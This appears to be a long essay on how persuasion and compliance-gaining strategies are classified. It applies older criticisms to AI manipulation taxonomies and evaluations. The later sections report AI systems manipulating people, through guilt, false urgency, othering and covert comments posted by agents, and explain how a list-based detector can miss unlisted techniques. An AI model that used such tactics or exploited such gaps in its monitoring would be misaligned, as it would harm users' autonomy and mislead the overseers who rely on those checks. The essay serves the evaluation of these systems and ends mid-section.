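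A long list isn't necessarily more complete than a short one. Changing Minds contrasts the 64 strategies with psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of influence, which it treats as an attempt to make the list as short as possible. A single category called "attempts to gain compliance" would be exhaustive but useless. A longer list makes finer distinctions, and each distinction needs a boundary that coders can apply. Sixteen categories make 120 pairs, while 64 make 2,016. Most of those pairs will never cause confusion, but the merged list has far more that could.

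Merging lists also doesn't give the combined list a single basis for classifying messages. If one list classifies them by what the speaker offers and another by the speaker's manner, the combined list will contain both kinds of category unless someone reorganizes it. Some of the strategy names suggest that this happened. *Persuasion strategies for litigators and negotiators*, a study of lawyers' messages, used seven strategies that it credits to Kellermann's later work, and the labels also appear in the list of 64. They include "Equity", "Benefit (Other)", "Bargaining", "Cooperation", "It's Up To You" and "This Is The Way Things Are". Going by the names, equity is a standard of fairness, "Benefit (Other)" concerns who gains, and bargaining is a way of reaching agreement. A lawyer who says "Let's split the cost evenly and both avoid a trial" could be using equity, bargaining or cooperation.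 Detailed definitions might separate these strategies, but the categories aren't all based on the same feature of a message.

The labels were still of some use in the study of lawyers. "This Is The Way Things Are" messages were more common in litigation than in negotiation, while "Cooperation" messages were more common in negotiation. The other strategies showed no significant difference. The first two results make sense, because litigants try to establish facts before a court, while negotiators need each other's consent.

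The researcher used only seven of the 64 strategies, so the list didn't need to be complete or follow a single principle. A researcher can count appeals to cooperation to find out whether litigators make fewer of them than negotiators do. The coders still need a clear definition of cooperation, but they don't have to classify every other message. Kellermann and Cole's criticisms matter much more for claims about the whole range of messages, such as that people use promises more than any other strategy, or that they use more strategies with strangers than with friends.

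In *A Goal-Directed Approach to Gaining Compliance*, Kellermann (2004) went on to investigate how face threats constrain what people do to gain compliance. A face threat is a risk to someone's public image or freedom from imposition, and some goals create one. Asking a neighbour for a favour imposes on her, and telling her that her dog barks too much implies that she is a bad owner. This approach tries to explain people's choices by their goals. It doesn't fix the list of strategies, because a researcher who finds that people avoid one category when they ask for favours still has to tell that category from the others.

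### O'Keefe's response

*Communication Theory* followed Kellermann and Cole's article with O'Keefe's *From Strategy-Based to Feature-Based Analyses of Compliance Gaining Message Classification and Production*. O'Keefe proposed that researchers describe messages by their features instead of trying to fix the lists. A friendly promise could then be recorded as both friendly and a promise.

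## Can message features replace strategy lists?

In his 1994 reply to Kellermann and Cole, Daniel O'Keefe proposed that coders record message features, meaning properties on which messages vary. A coder records each feature by answering a small question, such as whether the message mentions a consequence or whether it refers to a past favour, rather than deciding which of Marwell and Schmitt's sixteen strategies the message belongs to.

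Estate agents have a similar choice. An agent who sorts houses into bungalows, family homes and houses in need of repair could disagree with a colleague about where to put a run-down bungalow with four bedrooms. Recording the number of floors, the number of bedrooms and the state of the roof avoids that disagreement, because the house no longer has to fit into a single category.

Coding features works well where strategies in the 1967 list overlap and no sensible rule could settle which one applies. For example, "After all we've saved for your education, it would be wrong to waste it" fits both debt and moral appeal. A coder of features records that the message mentions a past favour and that it calls refusal wrong, without having to rank the two. Researchers can also calculate a separate kappa for each feature to find which judgement coders disagree on.

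### What counts as a feature?

O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, explained why a feature should be something in the message itself and not an effect on the listener. He was writing about persuasion experiments, in which researchers often ask participants whether they noticed the difference between two messages. If one message has more words than another, it is longer even if participants don't notice.

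Researchers have defined other message properties by their effects. Some call a message vivid only if people perceive it as vivid, or call it a strong fear appeal only if it frightens them. In one prominent theory of persuasion, an argument is strong if it produces mostly favourable thoughts in people who have been told to think about it. O'Keefe objected that such definitions don't help people write messages. A health campaigner would learn that frightening messages work, but not what to put in them.

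The same problem would arise if researchers defined a threat as any message that makes the target feel threatened. They could find that threats which frighten people also make them comply, but they still wouldn't know what the speakers had said.

### Earlier doubts about labelling whole messages

Other researchers had already partly shifted from listing strategies to describing their features. Parsons defined his four types by two variables in 1963. In 1981 Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin looked for properties that distinguish strategies, but used them to support a new list. In *The Discourse of Requests* (1984), Tracy, Craig and colleagues assessed the compliance-gaining approach as a way of studying requests.

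Requests are hard to classify with any list because an ordinary request does several things at once. In "Sorry to bother you, I know you're busy, but could you possibly lend me the car tonight? I'll fill the tank", the speaker apologizes, admits that the request is a nuisance, asks, and offers something in return. A coder using the 1967 list would probably label the whole message a promise. "Lend me the car and I'll fill the tank" would get the same label, so the coding would miss most of the differences between the two requests.

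In their draft paper *Managing the Flow of Ideas* (1993), Barbara O'Keefe and Lambert broadened this objection. They used the term "holistic-functional" for labelling a whole stretch of talk by its purpose, and gave Marwell and Schmitt's list as an example. They accepted that this approach had produced useful information about how people use messages and with what effects, but argued that it takes for granted that a message is a single coherent act, when researchers ought to test whether it is.

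To test it, they and their colleagues split messages into "thought units", each roughly one independent clause, and grouped the units that expressed the same idea. They did this in three studies:

| What the speaker had to do | Messages | Kinds of idea |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a friend who keeps breaking dates | 320 | 72 |
| Tell a student that an honor society has turned him or her down | 228 | 21 |
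| Deal with a patient's compliance, as a pharmacist | 85 | 61 |

If people chose a strategy and then carried it out, certain ideas should have appeared together in their messages, but mostly they didn't. In the pharmacy study, the researchers grouped the ideas into eleven themes and correlated how fully each message developed them. Only 7 of the 55 correlations were statistically significant, and all seven were below 0.30. About three would be expected to reach the 5 per cent level by chance. Only three of the eleven themes affected how effective the messages seemed. Barbara O'Keefe and Lambert concluded that a message is a collection of thoughts, each of which may have its own effects.

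These results count against the idea that messages come in ready-made packages. They are weaker evidence against the categories themselves, because two messages can belong to the same category without having any ideas in common. A father who offers his son money has little reason to also offer him a later bedtime, so the two offers might almost never appear together, even though both are promises. The studies also covered more than compliance gaining, since someone who breaks the news about an honor society isn't asking for anything.

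### Rewriting the sixteen strategies as features

Marwell and Schmitt's list is a good test case for the proposal. The analysis below is reconstructed from their definitions and is not O'Keefe's own.

It starts with two features: who or what brings the consequence, and whether the consequence is good or bad. These features already sort half of the list, from promise to negative esteem, into a grid of eight cells, so they can replace the separate definitions of those eight strategies.

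*The Argumentative Structure Of Some Persuasive Appeal Variations* (2010) similarly argues that one fairly simple contrast underlies many kinds of persuasive message that researchers had treated as different. Those messages also appeal to consequences, so message features may work best for appeals of that kind.

To include the eight strategies outside the grid, a researcher has to add more features:

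| Added feature | Strategies it brings in |
|---|---|
| **Whom the consequence affects:** the target, the speaker or someone else | Altruism |
| **When the consequence starts:** already or later | Pre-giving, aversive stimulation |
| **Whether the message mentions a past favour** | Debt |
| **Whether it calls refusal wrong** | Moral appeal |
| **What kind of person it says would comply or refuse:** good, bad or not mentioned | Positive altercasting, negative altercasting |
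| **Whether the wording is friendly** | Liking |

Two features were enough to cover the first eight strategies, but the other half of the list needs six more. Four of those six cover only one strategy each, so in this half the reconstruction mostly gives the old strategies new names.

Even so, the relabelled half is more useful than before, because features can combine. For "Everyone will think you're childish if you don't study", the coder can record both a bad consequence from people the target values and a description of the kind of person who would refuse, instead of choosing between negative esteem and negative altercasting. Features also separate the two meanings of altruism, since the speaker gains in "Do it for me" and someone else gains in "Do it for your sister". A plain request can now be coded too, as a message with a request and none of the eight features.

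Features can also turn up messages that a list passes over. The eight cells link good consequences to complying and bad ones to refusing, but a speaker can mix them. Suppose Dick's father has allowances and the car to bargain with:

| | Something good | Something bad |
|---|---|---|
| **If Dick studies** | "Study and I'll raise your allowance." | "Study and I won't take the car away." |
| **If Dick doesn't study** | "Don't study and you won't get a raise." | "Don't study and I'll take the car away." |

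The messages at the top left and bottom right are clearly a promise and a threat. The other two are harder to name because, as with Baldwin's bonuses, the right name depends on what Dick was expecting. Someone coding features can leave the name undecided and record what the father mentioned and which choice he attached it to.

### Starting from the speaker's goals

A record of features describes a message without explaining why anyone would send it. James Dillard, a communication scholar, started instead by asking what people are trying to get from each other.

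For Dillard (1989), in *Types of influence goals in personal relationships*, people recalled an occasion when they had set out to influence someone close to them, and described their goal. Cluster analysis sorted the goals into six groups:

- giving advice about lifestyle
- giving advice about health
- gaining assistance
- sharing an activity
- changing someone's political stance
- changing a relationship

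The groups differed on all nine variables that Dillard used to check them. They also related differently to three aspects of the messages people used, so knowing someone's goal helps a researcher predict what they will say.

Goals are hard to classify too. The two kinds of advice differ in topic, while advice and assistance differ in who is supposed to benefit. A friend who urges another to stop drinking could be giving advice about lifestyle, health or both. The list also changed much as the strategy lists had. A later version merged the two advice goals, widened political stance to "change orientation", and added obtaining permission and enforcing rights and obligations, for a total of seven goals. Enforcement may have been missing earlier because people who recall influencing friends and relatives might not think of a landlord demanding the rent.

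Dillard built the goals into a theory, which he first set out in 1990 and which became known as goals-plans-action theory. It divides the production of a message into three stages. Suppose a woman wants to borrow her neighbour's ladder:

1. **Goals.** Borrowing the ladder is her primary goal, the one that starts the process. Secondary goals then limit what she is willing to do to get it. She may want to stay true to her principles, behave properly in the conversation, keep the neighbour's friendship, avoid spending money and keep her temper.
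2. **Plans.** She thinks of a general approach, such as asking for help, and then of the details, such as explaining that her own ladder is too short. She looks first for plans that are familiar to her, and tries others if these seem unlikely to work.
3. **Action.** She speaks to her neighbour.

Gregory Shepherd objected that people often talk without pursuing any goal. Dillard and Schrader replied by distinguishing purposeful action from other behaviour. The objection applies less to compliance gaining, which is by definition an attempt to achieve something.

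The theory describes the action stage by four properties: how explicit the message is, how much dominance the speaker shows, how far the speaker argues for the request, and how much control the speaker has over the outcome. These are message features, so the theory combines the two reforms. A hint is less explicit than a request, and a promise gives the speaker more control over the outcome than positive expertise does. The theory also gives a reason to choose some features over others, because it holds that speakers adjust them to suit their goals.

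But four features leave out a great deal. "Lend me the ladder and I'll mow your lawn" and "Lend me the ladder or I'll report your bonfire" are equally explicit, and in both the speaker controls what happens next. They differ in dominance, but dominance is only part of the difference between offering a favour and blackmailing someone.

Secondary goals also make it harder to give each message a single label. Wilson's *Coordinating compliance and face goals within persuasive messages* studied how people seek compliance while also protecting or attacking the target's identity and freedom, and trying to look good themselves. The same sentence may serve all of these goals, so labeling a message by one goal, such as "gaining assistance", can be as incomplete as labeling it by one strategy, such as "promise".

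Wilson also tested a model of where the goals come from, with mixed results. He expected the goals people reported to depend on which goals they had recently been reminded of and on how varied their descriptions of other people usually were. One of his four experiments supported the model and two did not. In the remaining one, the reminders affected goals only among people who described others in varied terms, and only when it was unclear why the target had failed to meet an obligation. These results are reason to doubt that a researcher can infer a speaker's goals from the situation, but they are not evidence that people have only one goal at a time.

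### What a set of features can miss

No set of features can cover everything about a message, including its length, tone, number of metaphors and time of day, so someone has to decide which features matter. With a strategy list, a coder can write "none of these" when no category fits, and the researcher will see that something is missing. With a set of features, the researcher may not see the gap. For example, "Do your maths, because I'm your father" has none of the eight features in the reconstruction, so its record would be identical to the one for "Please go and do your maths", and nothing in the data would show that the father's claim to authority had been left out.

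Researchers can reduce this risk by asking coders to note any reason for complying that the features didn't capture. If coders often mention authority, it needs its own feature.

Some features also depend on more than a message's wording. Whether a consequence is good depends on what the target wants, so the tidiest feature in the reconstruction doesn't fully meet O'Keefe's own standard. Friendliness has the same difficulty as vividness. A researcher could define it by greetings, thanks and compliments, but people also use all three sarcastically.

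Barbara O'Keefe and Lambert thought this problem went deep because, in their view, a form of words has no function outside its context. "It's getting late" can be a request to leave, a refusal of another drink or a reason to drive faster. Their evidence came from the study of the friend who keeps breaking dates. Lambert had undergraduates tick which of 121 listed thoughts they had about the situation and write a reply to the friend. He then trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to predict the ideas in people's replies from their thoughts. In the trained network, quite different and even contradictory thoughts could make the same idea more likely. Two people might both write "I was really looking forward to seeing you", one out of affection and the other as a reproach. O'Keefe and Lambert used this result to argue against strategies, but it also applies to features,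 because a coder would code both sentences the same way.

Combinations of features are harder to code reliably than single features. If two coders agree on 90 per cent of messages for each of eight features, and their disagreements on one feature are unrelated to those on the others, they will describe only about 43 per cent of messages identically (0.9^8).

It is tempting to analyse the features one at a time, but that can hide an effect completely. Suppose researchers collect equal numbers of four kinds of message and find out how often the target complied:

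| | Friendly | Curt |
|---|---|---|
| **Promise** | 60% | 20% |
| **Threat** | 20% | 60% |

If promises and threats each work 40 per cent of the time, and so do friendly and curt messages, a researcher who tests each feature separately will conclude that neither makes any difference, even if the best combination works three times as often as the worst. Researchers can find such effects by testing features in pairs, but eight features make 28 pairs, and most studies don't have enough messages to test them all.

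A strategy list can still be more useful when the point of a message depends on the message as a whole. Features are enough to identify an open threat, which a researcher can define as a bad consequence that the speaker will bring about, and count from the record. But suppose Dick's father says, "Your brother never did his homework either. Have you spoken to him lately?" The message contains no request, stated consequence or mention of right or wrong, so a coder of features has almost nothing to record. Anyone who knows that the brother is out of work will hear a warning, and a coder using Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin's list could label the message "warning" or "hinting".

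## Do AI persuasion and manipulation lists repeat the same faults?

Researchers who study how AI systems influence people still make strategy lists. Here, an AI manipulation list means any list of persuasive or manipulative techniques used to label, test or restrict what AI systems say. Some cover persuasion in general, and others only manipulation.

The AI lists repeat the faults that critics had found in the older lists by 1994: overlap, mixed principles of classification, and gaps. However, some of the AI lists' makers admit that their lists are incomplete, and several have published useful checks on whether coders agree.

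### A list of 41 strategies with roots in 1967

Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, examined which strategies are associated with donations to charity. They used 1,017 typed online conversations, collected by other researchers, in which one person tries to persuade another to give part of their pay for the task to Save the Children. Both speakers are human, but Petrova and colleagues used three language models to label the persuaders' 10,600 turns.

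They started from Cialdini's principles of influence and Marwell and Schmitt's sixteen strategies, then added entries from research on fear appeals, framing and emotional manipulation, for a total of 45 candidates. In a pilot, several were hard to tell apart, such as appeals to morality and appeals to values. After merging and refining these, they had 41 strategies in 11 categories, plus nine labels for turns that manage the conversation, such as greetings.

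Petrova and colleagues give each strategy a definition, a set of typical markers and rules for deciding doubtful cases, but they give no principle of division for the list as a whole and no rule for deciding when it is complete. The final list still has both "moral appeal" and "appeal to values", despite the trouble in the pilot. It also has both "rational appeal" and "logical appeal", and separate appeals to emotion, empathy and sympathy. A persuader could easily combine threat with "foot-in-the-door", because threat depends on what a message says and "foot-in-the-door" depends on the order of requests, with a small one coming before a larger one.

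The list also mixes Marwell and Schmitt's strategies with their broader factors. Petrova and colleagues put "rewarding activity", one of the factors, beside promise and pre-giving, two of the strategies it covers. An offer of a reward for donating therefore fits both "rewarding activity" and "promise". The main model labelled 71 turns "rewarding activity" and none "promise", so anyone who looked only at the "promise" count would conclude that nobody had made one.

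### Shorter lists of persuasion strategies

Chen and Yang (2021), in *Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasion Strategies*, come closer to a principle of division. They drew on psychological theories that people either weigh the merits of a message or rely on simple cues. Of their eight strategies, credibility, evidence and impact depend on people weighing the merits, while commitment, emotion, politeness, reciprocity and scarcity work as cues.

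This principle concerns what happens in the listener's mind, so a coder can't see it in the message. One lender may study a borrower's repayment record, while another just notices that there is one. The principle also doesn't separate the strategies within each group, such as politeness, which concerns wording, and scarcity, which concerns content.

Chen and Yang compiled their eight strategies by merging those from earlier studies, then applied them to written requests on three websites: one for charitable loans, one for personal loans and one where people ask strangers for free pizza. Their examples show how close some of the categories are. "Loan expiring today and still needs $650" illustrates scarcity, while "$225 to go and 1 A+ member on the loan" illustrates evidence, though both state how much money is still needed. They also use "I haven't ate a meal in two days" as an example of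 scarcity, but a coder could reasonably call it emotion or evidence.

They describe the list as generic and representative without giving a rule for completeness. They also moved different rare strategies into an "other" category on each website, so emotion kept its own label only on the pizza forum and commitment only on the charitable loan site. Researchers therefore can't use these labels to tell whether people appeal to emotion more when asking for pizza or for money.

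Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, reused the eight strategies to classify arguments that language models had written to change opinions. They had models pick the top three strategies in each argument and found that evidence, credibility and impact were the most common. They concluded that language models rely mainly on information. That may be true, but the method made the result likely. Exactly three of the eight strategies are based on information, and a coder who must name three for an argument about public policy will probably name those. Reciprocity, by contrast, suits someone who is asking for a loan and can offer to repay it with interest.

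In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) told models which of eleven listed strategies to use when convincing another model of something false, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris when he had worked in Munich. They claim "comprehensive and representative coverage" of human persuasive tactics because the eleven cover emotion, reasoning, social influence and the management of information. But a list can include something from each of these areas and still miss a great deal, and this one omits promises, threats and debts. Those may be of little use for changing a model's answer to a factual question, so leaving them out may not have harmed the experiment, but it does count against the claim of comprehensive coverage.

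Giving instructions also hides overlaps between strategies, because nobody has to sort the results. Writing ready-made messages had the same effect in the checklist studies. In one of Ju and colleagues' examples of the authority strategy, the speaker claims to be a scholar, then cites an institute and a journal. This example would also fit "argument quantity", another of the eleven strategies.

Researchers also use the list of 40 techniques that Zeng and colleagues published in 2024 as a ready-made labelling scheme. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short tutorial on how AI works makes people harder for AI to persuade. It used a model to label the AI persuaders' sentences with techniques from the list. The study had to add a label for sentences with no strategy, such as greetings and small talk, because the list had no such label.

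Fan and colleagues report their results in broader groups, including information-based, emotion-based, scarcity-based and "information bias" strategies. Judging by the names, the last group is defined by whether information is slanted, and the others by the kind of appeal a message makes. If so, when a hotel-booking agent says "Only two rooms left" without mentioning the empty hotel next door, its message could belong in both the scarcity and information bias groups. Any overlap matters because these were the two most common groups for their hotel agent, with information bias at 23.2 per cent and scarcity at 15 per cent.

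### Lists that aim at manipulation

A list of manipulative techniques also needs to separate manipulation from honest persuasion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two by how the AI system tries to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. Rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits mental shortcuts and biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves.

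This principle is clear, though El-Sayed and colleagues accept that it is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise while shaming the client's body. A coder who had to give the conversation one label would leave out either the evidence or the shaming.

The principle also doesn't organize their list, which names six mechanisms of persuasion:

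- trust and rapport
- anthropomorphism, or seeming human
- personalisation
- deception and lack of transparency
- manipulative strategies
- alteration of the choice environment

El-Sayed and colleagues define deception as a special case of manipulation, but they list deception and manipulative strategies as separate mechanisms. They include threats among the manipulative strategies, although they also class threatening language as coercion, which they separate from every kind of persuasion. The 37 features under the six mechanisms also differ in type. Flattery is something a system says, remembering details about a user is a capability, and gaze applies only to systems with a face.

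El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that features may overlap and that an exhaustive list is infeasible. They chose the mechanisms through a literature review and workshops with academics, and kept only those with clear links to persuasion in existing research. This rule keeps speculation off the list, but it excludes any technique too new for researchers to have studied.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, turned part of this work into a test of a Google model. After consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, they chose eight manipulative cues that seemed most important for detecting threats to people's ability to reason for themselves:

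- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, or turning people against a group
- making people doubt their environment
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Akbulut and colleagues had a second model check each response for the eight cues. It could record several cues in one response, so it didn't have to choose between overlapping ones. In conversations about public policy, 30.3 per cent of responses contained at least one cue when the researchers had told the tested model to manipulate, compared with 8.8 per cent when they had given it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive.

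These percentages depend on the choice of cues. Fake expertise is on the 2024 list but not among the eight cues, so a response that invented a professor to support its case could count as free of manipulation. Two of the eight, false promises and false urgency, also have the old problem with deceit, because a transcript often doesn't show what is false.

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,000 annotated dialogues from films, where manipulation can be easier to recognize because the audience usually knows what each character wants. The annotations record the manipulator's technique separately from the vulnerability it exploits in the victim. This is sound classification, much like Parsons's crossing of two variables. If a character tells her lonely brother that nobody else will ever put up with him, a coder can record both the insult and the loneliness.

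*SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) extends this work to reality television, where several people may manipulate one another at once. Its list adapts earlier research on manipulation and follows the MentalManip scheme, so any similarity between the two lists is weak evidence that either identifies the natural kinds of manipulation. Similarly, the many questionnaires that reused Marwell and Schmitt's strategies didn't confirm them.

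*DarkBench* (2025) tests language models for "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer users against their interests. The paper acknowledges that its selection and definitions may reflect its authors' perspectives and biases. The warning is fair, but readers can't tell from it what the paper left out.

*CogManip* (2026) scores each four-turn dialogue from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, so coders don't have to pick one label. Overlap between strategies becomes a problem when the researchers combine the scores into measures of overall intensity and variety. Suppose a list includes both guilt and social pressure, and a chatbot says, "Every parent who cares has already signed up." If a coder gives it 6 on each, that one sentence adds 12 points and makes the chatbot look more versatile than a rival that uses a single, equally forceful tactic.

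### What happened when three models used the same list

Petrova and colleagues provide the fullest test of how such a list works in practice. They used Alibaba's Qwen3 as the main coder and two models from other companies, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Microsoft's Phi-4, as checks. Each model read a turn, up to five turns before it and the definitions, then chose a category and a strategy within it.

Agreement fell as the labels became finer. The table gives the range of Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, across the three pairs of models:

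| Decision | Kappa | All three models agree |
|---|---|---|
| **Persuasion or conversation management** | 0.66–0.75 | Not reported |
| **Category** | 0.44–0.62 | 47.5% of turns |
| **Strategy** | 0.38–0.54 | 34.1% of turns |

So at least one model chose a different strategy from the others on about two-thirds of turns. The figures include greetings and other routine turns, which made up 44 per cent of the total by Qwen3's count. If these are easier to label, agreement on the persuasive turns was even lower.

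Some of the disagreement may come from the models. No one has measured how well people agree when they use these 41 strategies, but Petrova and colleagues did compare Qwen3's labels with those that people had given 300 of the dialogues using a ten-strategy list. Because the two lists don't match, they had to reduce both to three broad types: persuasive appeals, persuasive questions and everything else. Even with only three types, kappa was just 0.507.

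Agreement looks much better when an expert checks the model's labels. The expert reviewed 100 turns, covering all the strategies the model had assigned, and confirmed the label in 84. This is compatible with the poor agreement between models, because the expert already knew which label the model had chosen. If a message fits both moral appeal and self-feeling, an expert could reasonably accept either label, but two coders working alone may well choose different ones. Overlap between strategies therefore lowers agreement less in this kind of check. Most of the 16 labels the expert rejected also involved similar strategies, such as emotional appeal and empathy appeal.

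The choice of coder also changed how common some kinds of persuasion seemed. Qwen3 coded 7.3 per cent of turns as framing and presentation, while Mistral coded less than 1 per cent that way. Petrova and colleagues made Qwen3 their main coder partly because it used all 11 categories. That is a practical reason, but it favours the coder that makes the list look most useful, and Mistral's low figure may have been correct.

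Qwen3 never used five of the 41 strategies, and it used another ten no more than seven times each. Six strategies accounted for about 68 per cent of the turns it labelled persuasive. The rare strategies could still be useful in other settings. People seldom use threats to get a stranger to help children, but a list for debt collectors might need several kinds of threat. Because the strategies were so rare here, the study provides little evidence of how well coders would recognize them.

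It also doesn't show whether the list is complete. Only 5.7 per cent of turns were labelled "non-persuasive other", but that label came under conversation management, so a model that had already classed a turn as persuasive couldn't choose it. A persuasive message that fit no category would have been put under the nearest strategy.

### Guilt: an unstable label with a stable result

How often a tactic appears to be used can depend heavily on which model codes the dialogues. Qwen3 found guilt induction in 104 dialogues, about 10 per cent of the total, while Mistral found it in 35 and Phi-4 in 36, about 3 per cent each. All three found it in only 16 dialogues, and Qwen3 alone found it in 63.

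The two-step procedure may have contributed. Petrova and colleagues placed guilt under norms, morality and values. One of their examples of guilt is "Kids are dying from hunger every minute. Don't you want to help stop that?" A model that classified this as an emotional appeal in the first step could not choose guilt in the second.

Yet the link between guilt and fewer donations was nearly the same with all three models' labels. By Qwen3's labels, people donated in 32.7 per cent of the dialogues with guilt and 56.0 per cent of those without, a gap of about 23 percentage points. The gap was 23.0 points with Mistral's labels and 23.9 with Phi-4's. The donation rate was also low, at 30.2 per cent, in the 63 dialogues that only Qwen3 had flagged, so the result doesn't depend on a few obvious cases.

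A category can be informative even when its boundary is unclear. Three people might disagree about who counts as tall, yet all find that tall people are more likely to hit their heads on low doorways. The guilt result is good evidence that the label identifies something connected with failed appeals.

It is weaker evidence that guilt puts people off. All three models labelled the same conversations, so the study repeated the coding but not the persuasion. The timing of the guilt also suggests another explanation:

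| First use of guilt | Dialogues | Donation rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Early** | 37 | 45.9% |
| **Middle** | 35 | 34.3% |
| **Late** | 32 | 15.6% |
| **None** | 913 | 56.0% |

Only the late group differed significantly from the conversations without guilt. Persuaders may have turned to guilt because the other person was already refusing, as persuaders in the older interview research turned to negative sanctions. The models' input also included the preceding turns, so a reluctant reply could have made them more likely to label the next plea as guilt. Petrova and colleagues tried to control for the other person's attitude by including how positive and interested that person sounded. Guilt was still associated with 40 per cent lower odds of a donation, but a measure of someone's average mood can't fully separate guilt that caused a refusal from guilt used in response to one.

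Akbulut and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different list and an AI persuader. In their policy conversations, appeals to guilt or fear were correlated with less movement towards the model's position, while othering and making people doubt their environment were correlated with more. The researchers didn't correct these correlations for the number of tests, and the model may have resorted to guilt when participants resisted. Still, finding the same pattern in a different setting makes it less likely that the guilt result is specific to one list.

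Petrova and colleagues had much less success with whole categories. None of the 11 was significantly associated with donations after they corrected for multiple tests. Predicting who donated from the nine more common categories together gave a pseudo R² of about 0.015. This measures how much better the predictions fit than giving every conversation the same chance of a donation, with 0 meaning no better. Given one conversation that led to a donation and one that didn't, these predictions would rank the first higher 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Adding how positive and interested the other person sounded raised the pseudo R² to 0.082.

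This doesn't prove that persuaders' words hardly matter. A typical conversation contained four or five strategies, and some categories were too common to distinguish one conversation from another. Norms, morality and values, for example, appeared in 72 per cent of the dialogues. That category also combined guilt, the only strategy with a significant negative association, with much gentler appeals. Guilt made up less than a tenth of the category's turns, so the combined category hid its association. Random labelling errors would have weakened the predictions further.

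### Evidence that some labels work well

Other researchers report much better agreement. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines comments that AI agents posted covertly in a field experiment that the experimenters later discontinued. Two human raters labelled the cognitive biases that the comments exploited and agreed with a kappa of 0.835, with no category below 0.757. A language model agreed with the two raters at 0.895 and 0.920.

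The researchers had revised their definitions after seeing the comments they used for this evaluation, and they call the model's accuracy an upper bound for new material. The result still shows that people and a model can apply well-defined categories consistently, at least to the kind of text the definitions were tuned for.

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) looks for persuasive techniques in everyday conversations with AI. Two experts independently labelled 53 AI responses and then discussed their disagreements. After the discussion, their agreement (kappa) was 0.847 when calculated over all decisions together, but only 0.597 when calculated for each technique and then averaged.

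The two figures differ because pooling gives common techniques more weight. If two coders reached 0.9 on a common technique and 0.3 on a rare one, the average would be 0.6, but the pooled figure could be close to 0.9. A reader who saw only the pooled figure would miss the low agreement on the rare technique, which might be the dangerous one. When the same experts labelled 65 Reddit comments, both figures were above 0.9. Agreement therefore depends on the texts as well as the list, and a good result for Reddit comments doesn't guarantee one for chatbots.

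The three studies that report kappa for individual labels compare as follows, with Chen and Yang's trained research assistants added:

| List | Coders | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| **Petrova and colleagues, 41 strategies** | Three models | 0.38–0.54 |
| **Chen and Yang, eight strategies** | Four research assistants | 0.54–0.62, depending on the website |
| ***Spontaneous Persuasion*, AI responses** | Two experts, after discussion | 0.60 averaged, 0.85 pooled |
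| ***How Far Did They Go?*, cognitive biases** | Two raters | 0.84 |

The figures aren't directly comparable because the coders, texts and procedures all differed, but they suggest that a short list isn't enough to produce good agreement. Chen and Yang had only eight strategies and trained their assistants on practice examples, yet their lowest agreement figure was about the same as the highest for the list of 41.

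Other checks are harder to compare. Fan and colleagues report that their model's labels were 88 per cent accurate, but that figure comes from one author checking 210 examples and isn't adjusted for chance. Akbulut and colleagues tested their judging model against 5,401 crowd-worker annotations of 499 responses, plus further annotations from experts. In *CogManip*, two annotators scored each of 1,680 samples. Having several people label the same text is better because it can reveal disagreements that a single checker would miss.

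None of these checks can reveal a missing category. If a chatbot wears someone down by repeating a request forty times, and the list has no label for persistence, two coders can agree perfectly while both missing the tactic.

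## What should makers of AI manipulation lists do differently?

Suppose a company checks its chatbot's replies against a list of manipulative techniques and finds none of them. The company would like to say that the chatbot doesn't manipulate people. Kellermann and Cole weren't writing about AI in 1994, but their criticisms give two reasons to be careful with such results:

1. If the categories overlap, the count for each technique depends on the coder.
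2. If no rule generates the categories, nothing about the list itself shows that it is complete.

Overlapping categories undermine claims about how often a chatbot uses each technique. In the donation study by Petrova and colleagues, for example, one model detected guilt in about three times as many dialogues as another did. The lack of a rule undermines the company's claim because a manipulative reply that fits no category isn't counted. Finding no listed technique therefore doesn't show that there was no manipulation.

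A list drawn up without a rule could still happen to be complete, and a test on fresh messages could provide evidence that it is. The company needs that evidence before it can treat a clean result as reassuring.

### What a 90 per cent detection rate can hide

Take an invented case in which a chatbot sends 100 manipulative messages. Eighty fit some label on the list, and a classifier, a program that assigns the labels, catches 90 per cent of those:

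| | Messages | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fit a label** | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| **Fit no label** | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| **Total** | 100 | 72 | 28 |

The company would report a recall, the share of target messages that a classifier finds, of 90 per cent, because it can measure recall only on examples of techniques it has listed. But the classifier missed 28 of the 100 manipulative messages. A better classifier could catch 8 of those, but even a perfect one would miss the other 20, which use unlisted techniques.

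Relying on the list can also lead the company to overestimate its progress. Suppose it trains the chatbot to avoid the listed techniques, and the messages that use them fall from 80 to 10 while the 20 unlisted ones continue. The classifier now catches 9 messages instead of 72, a drop of 87.5 per cent. The true total has fallen by only 70 per cent, from 100 to 30, and the classifier can't find two thirds of the manipulative messages that remain.

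Published recall figures have the same limit. Akbulut and colleagues tested the model used to detect their eight manipulative cues on clear, expert-labelled examples, and its recall was 0.938. On a harder set they built, which drew on replies that an earlier version of the model had flagged, its accuracy was only 0.573. The harder set was a good check on borderline cases, but both sets concerned the same eight cues, so neither could measure how much manipulation takes other forms.

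### When an imperfect list is good enough

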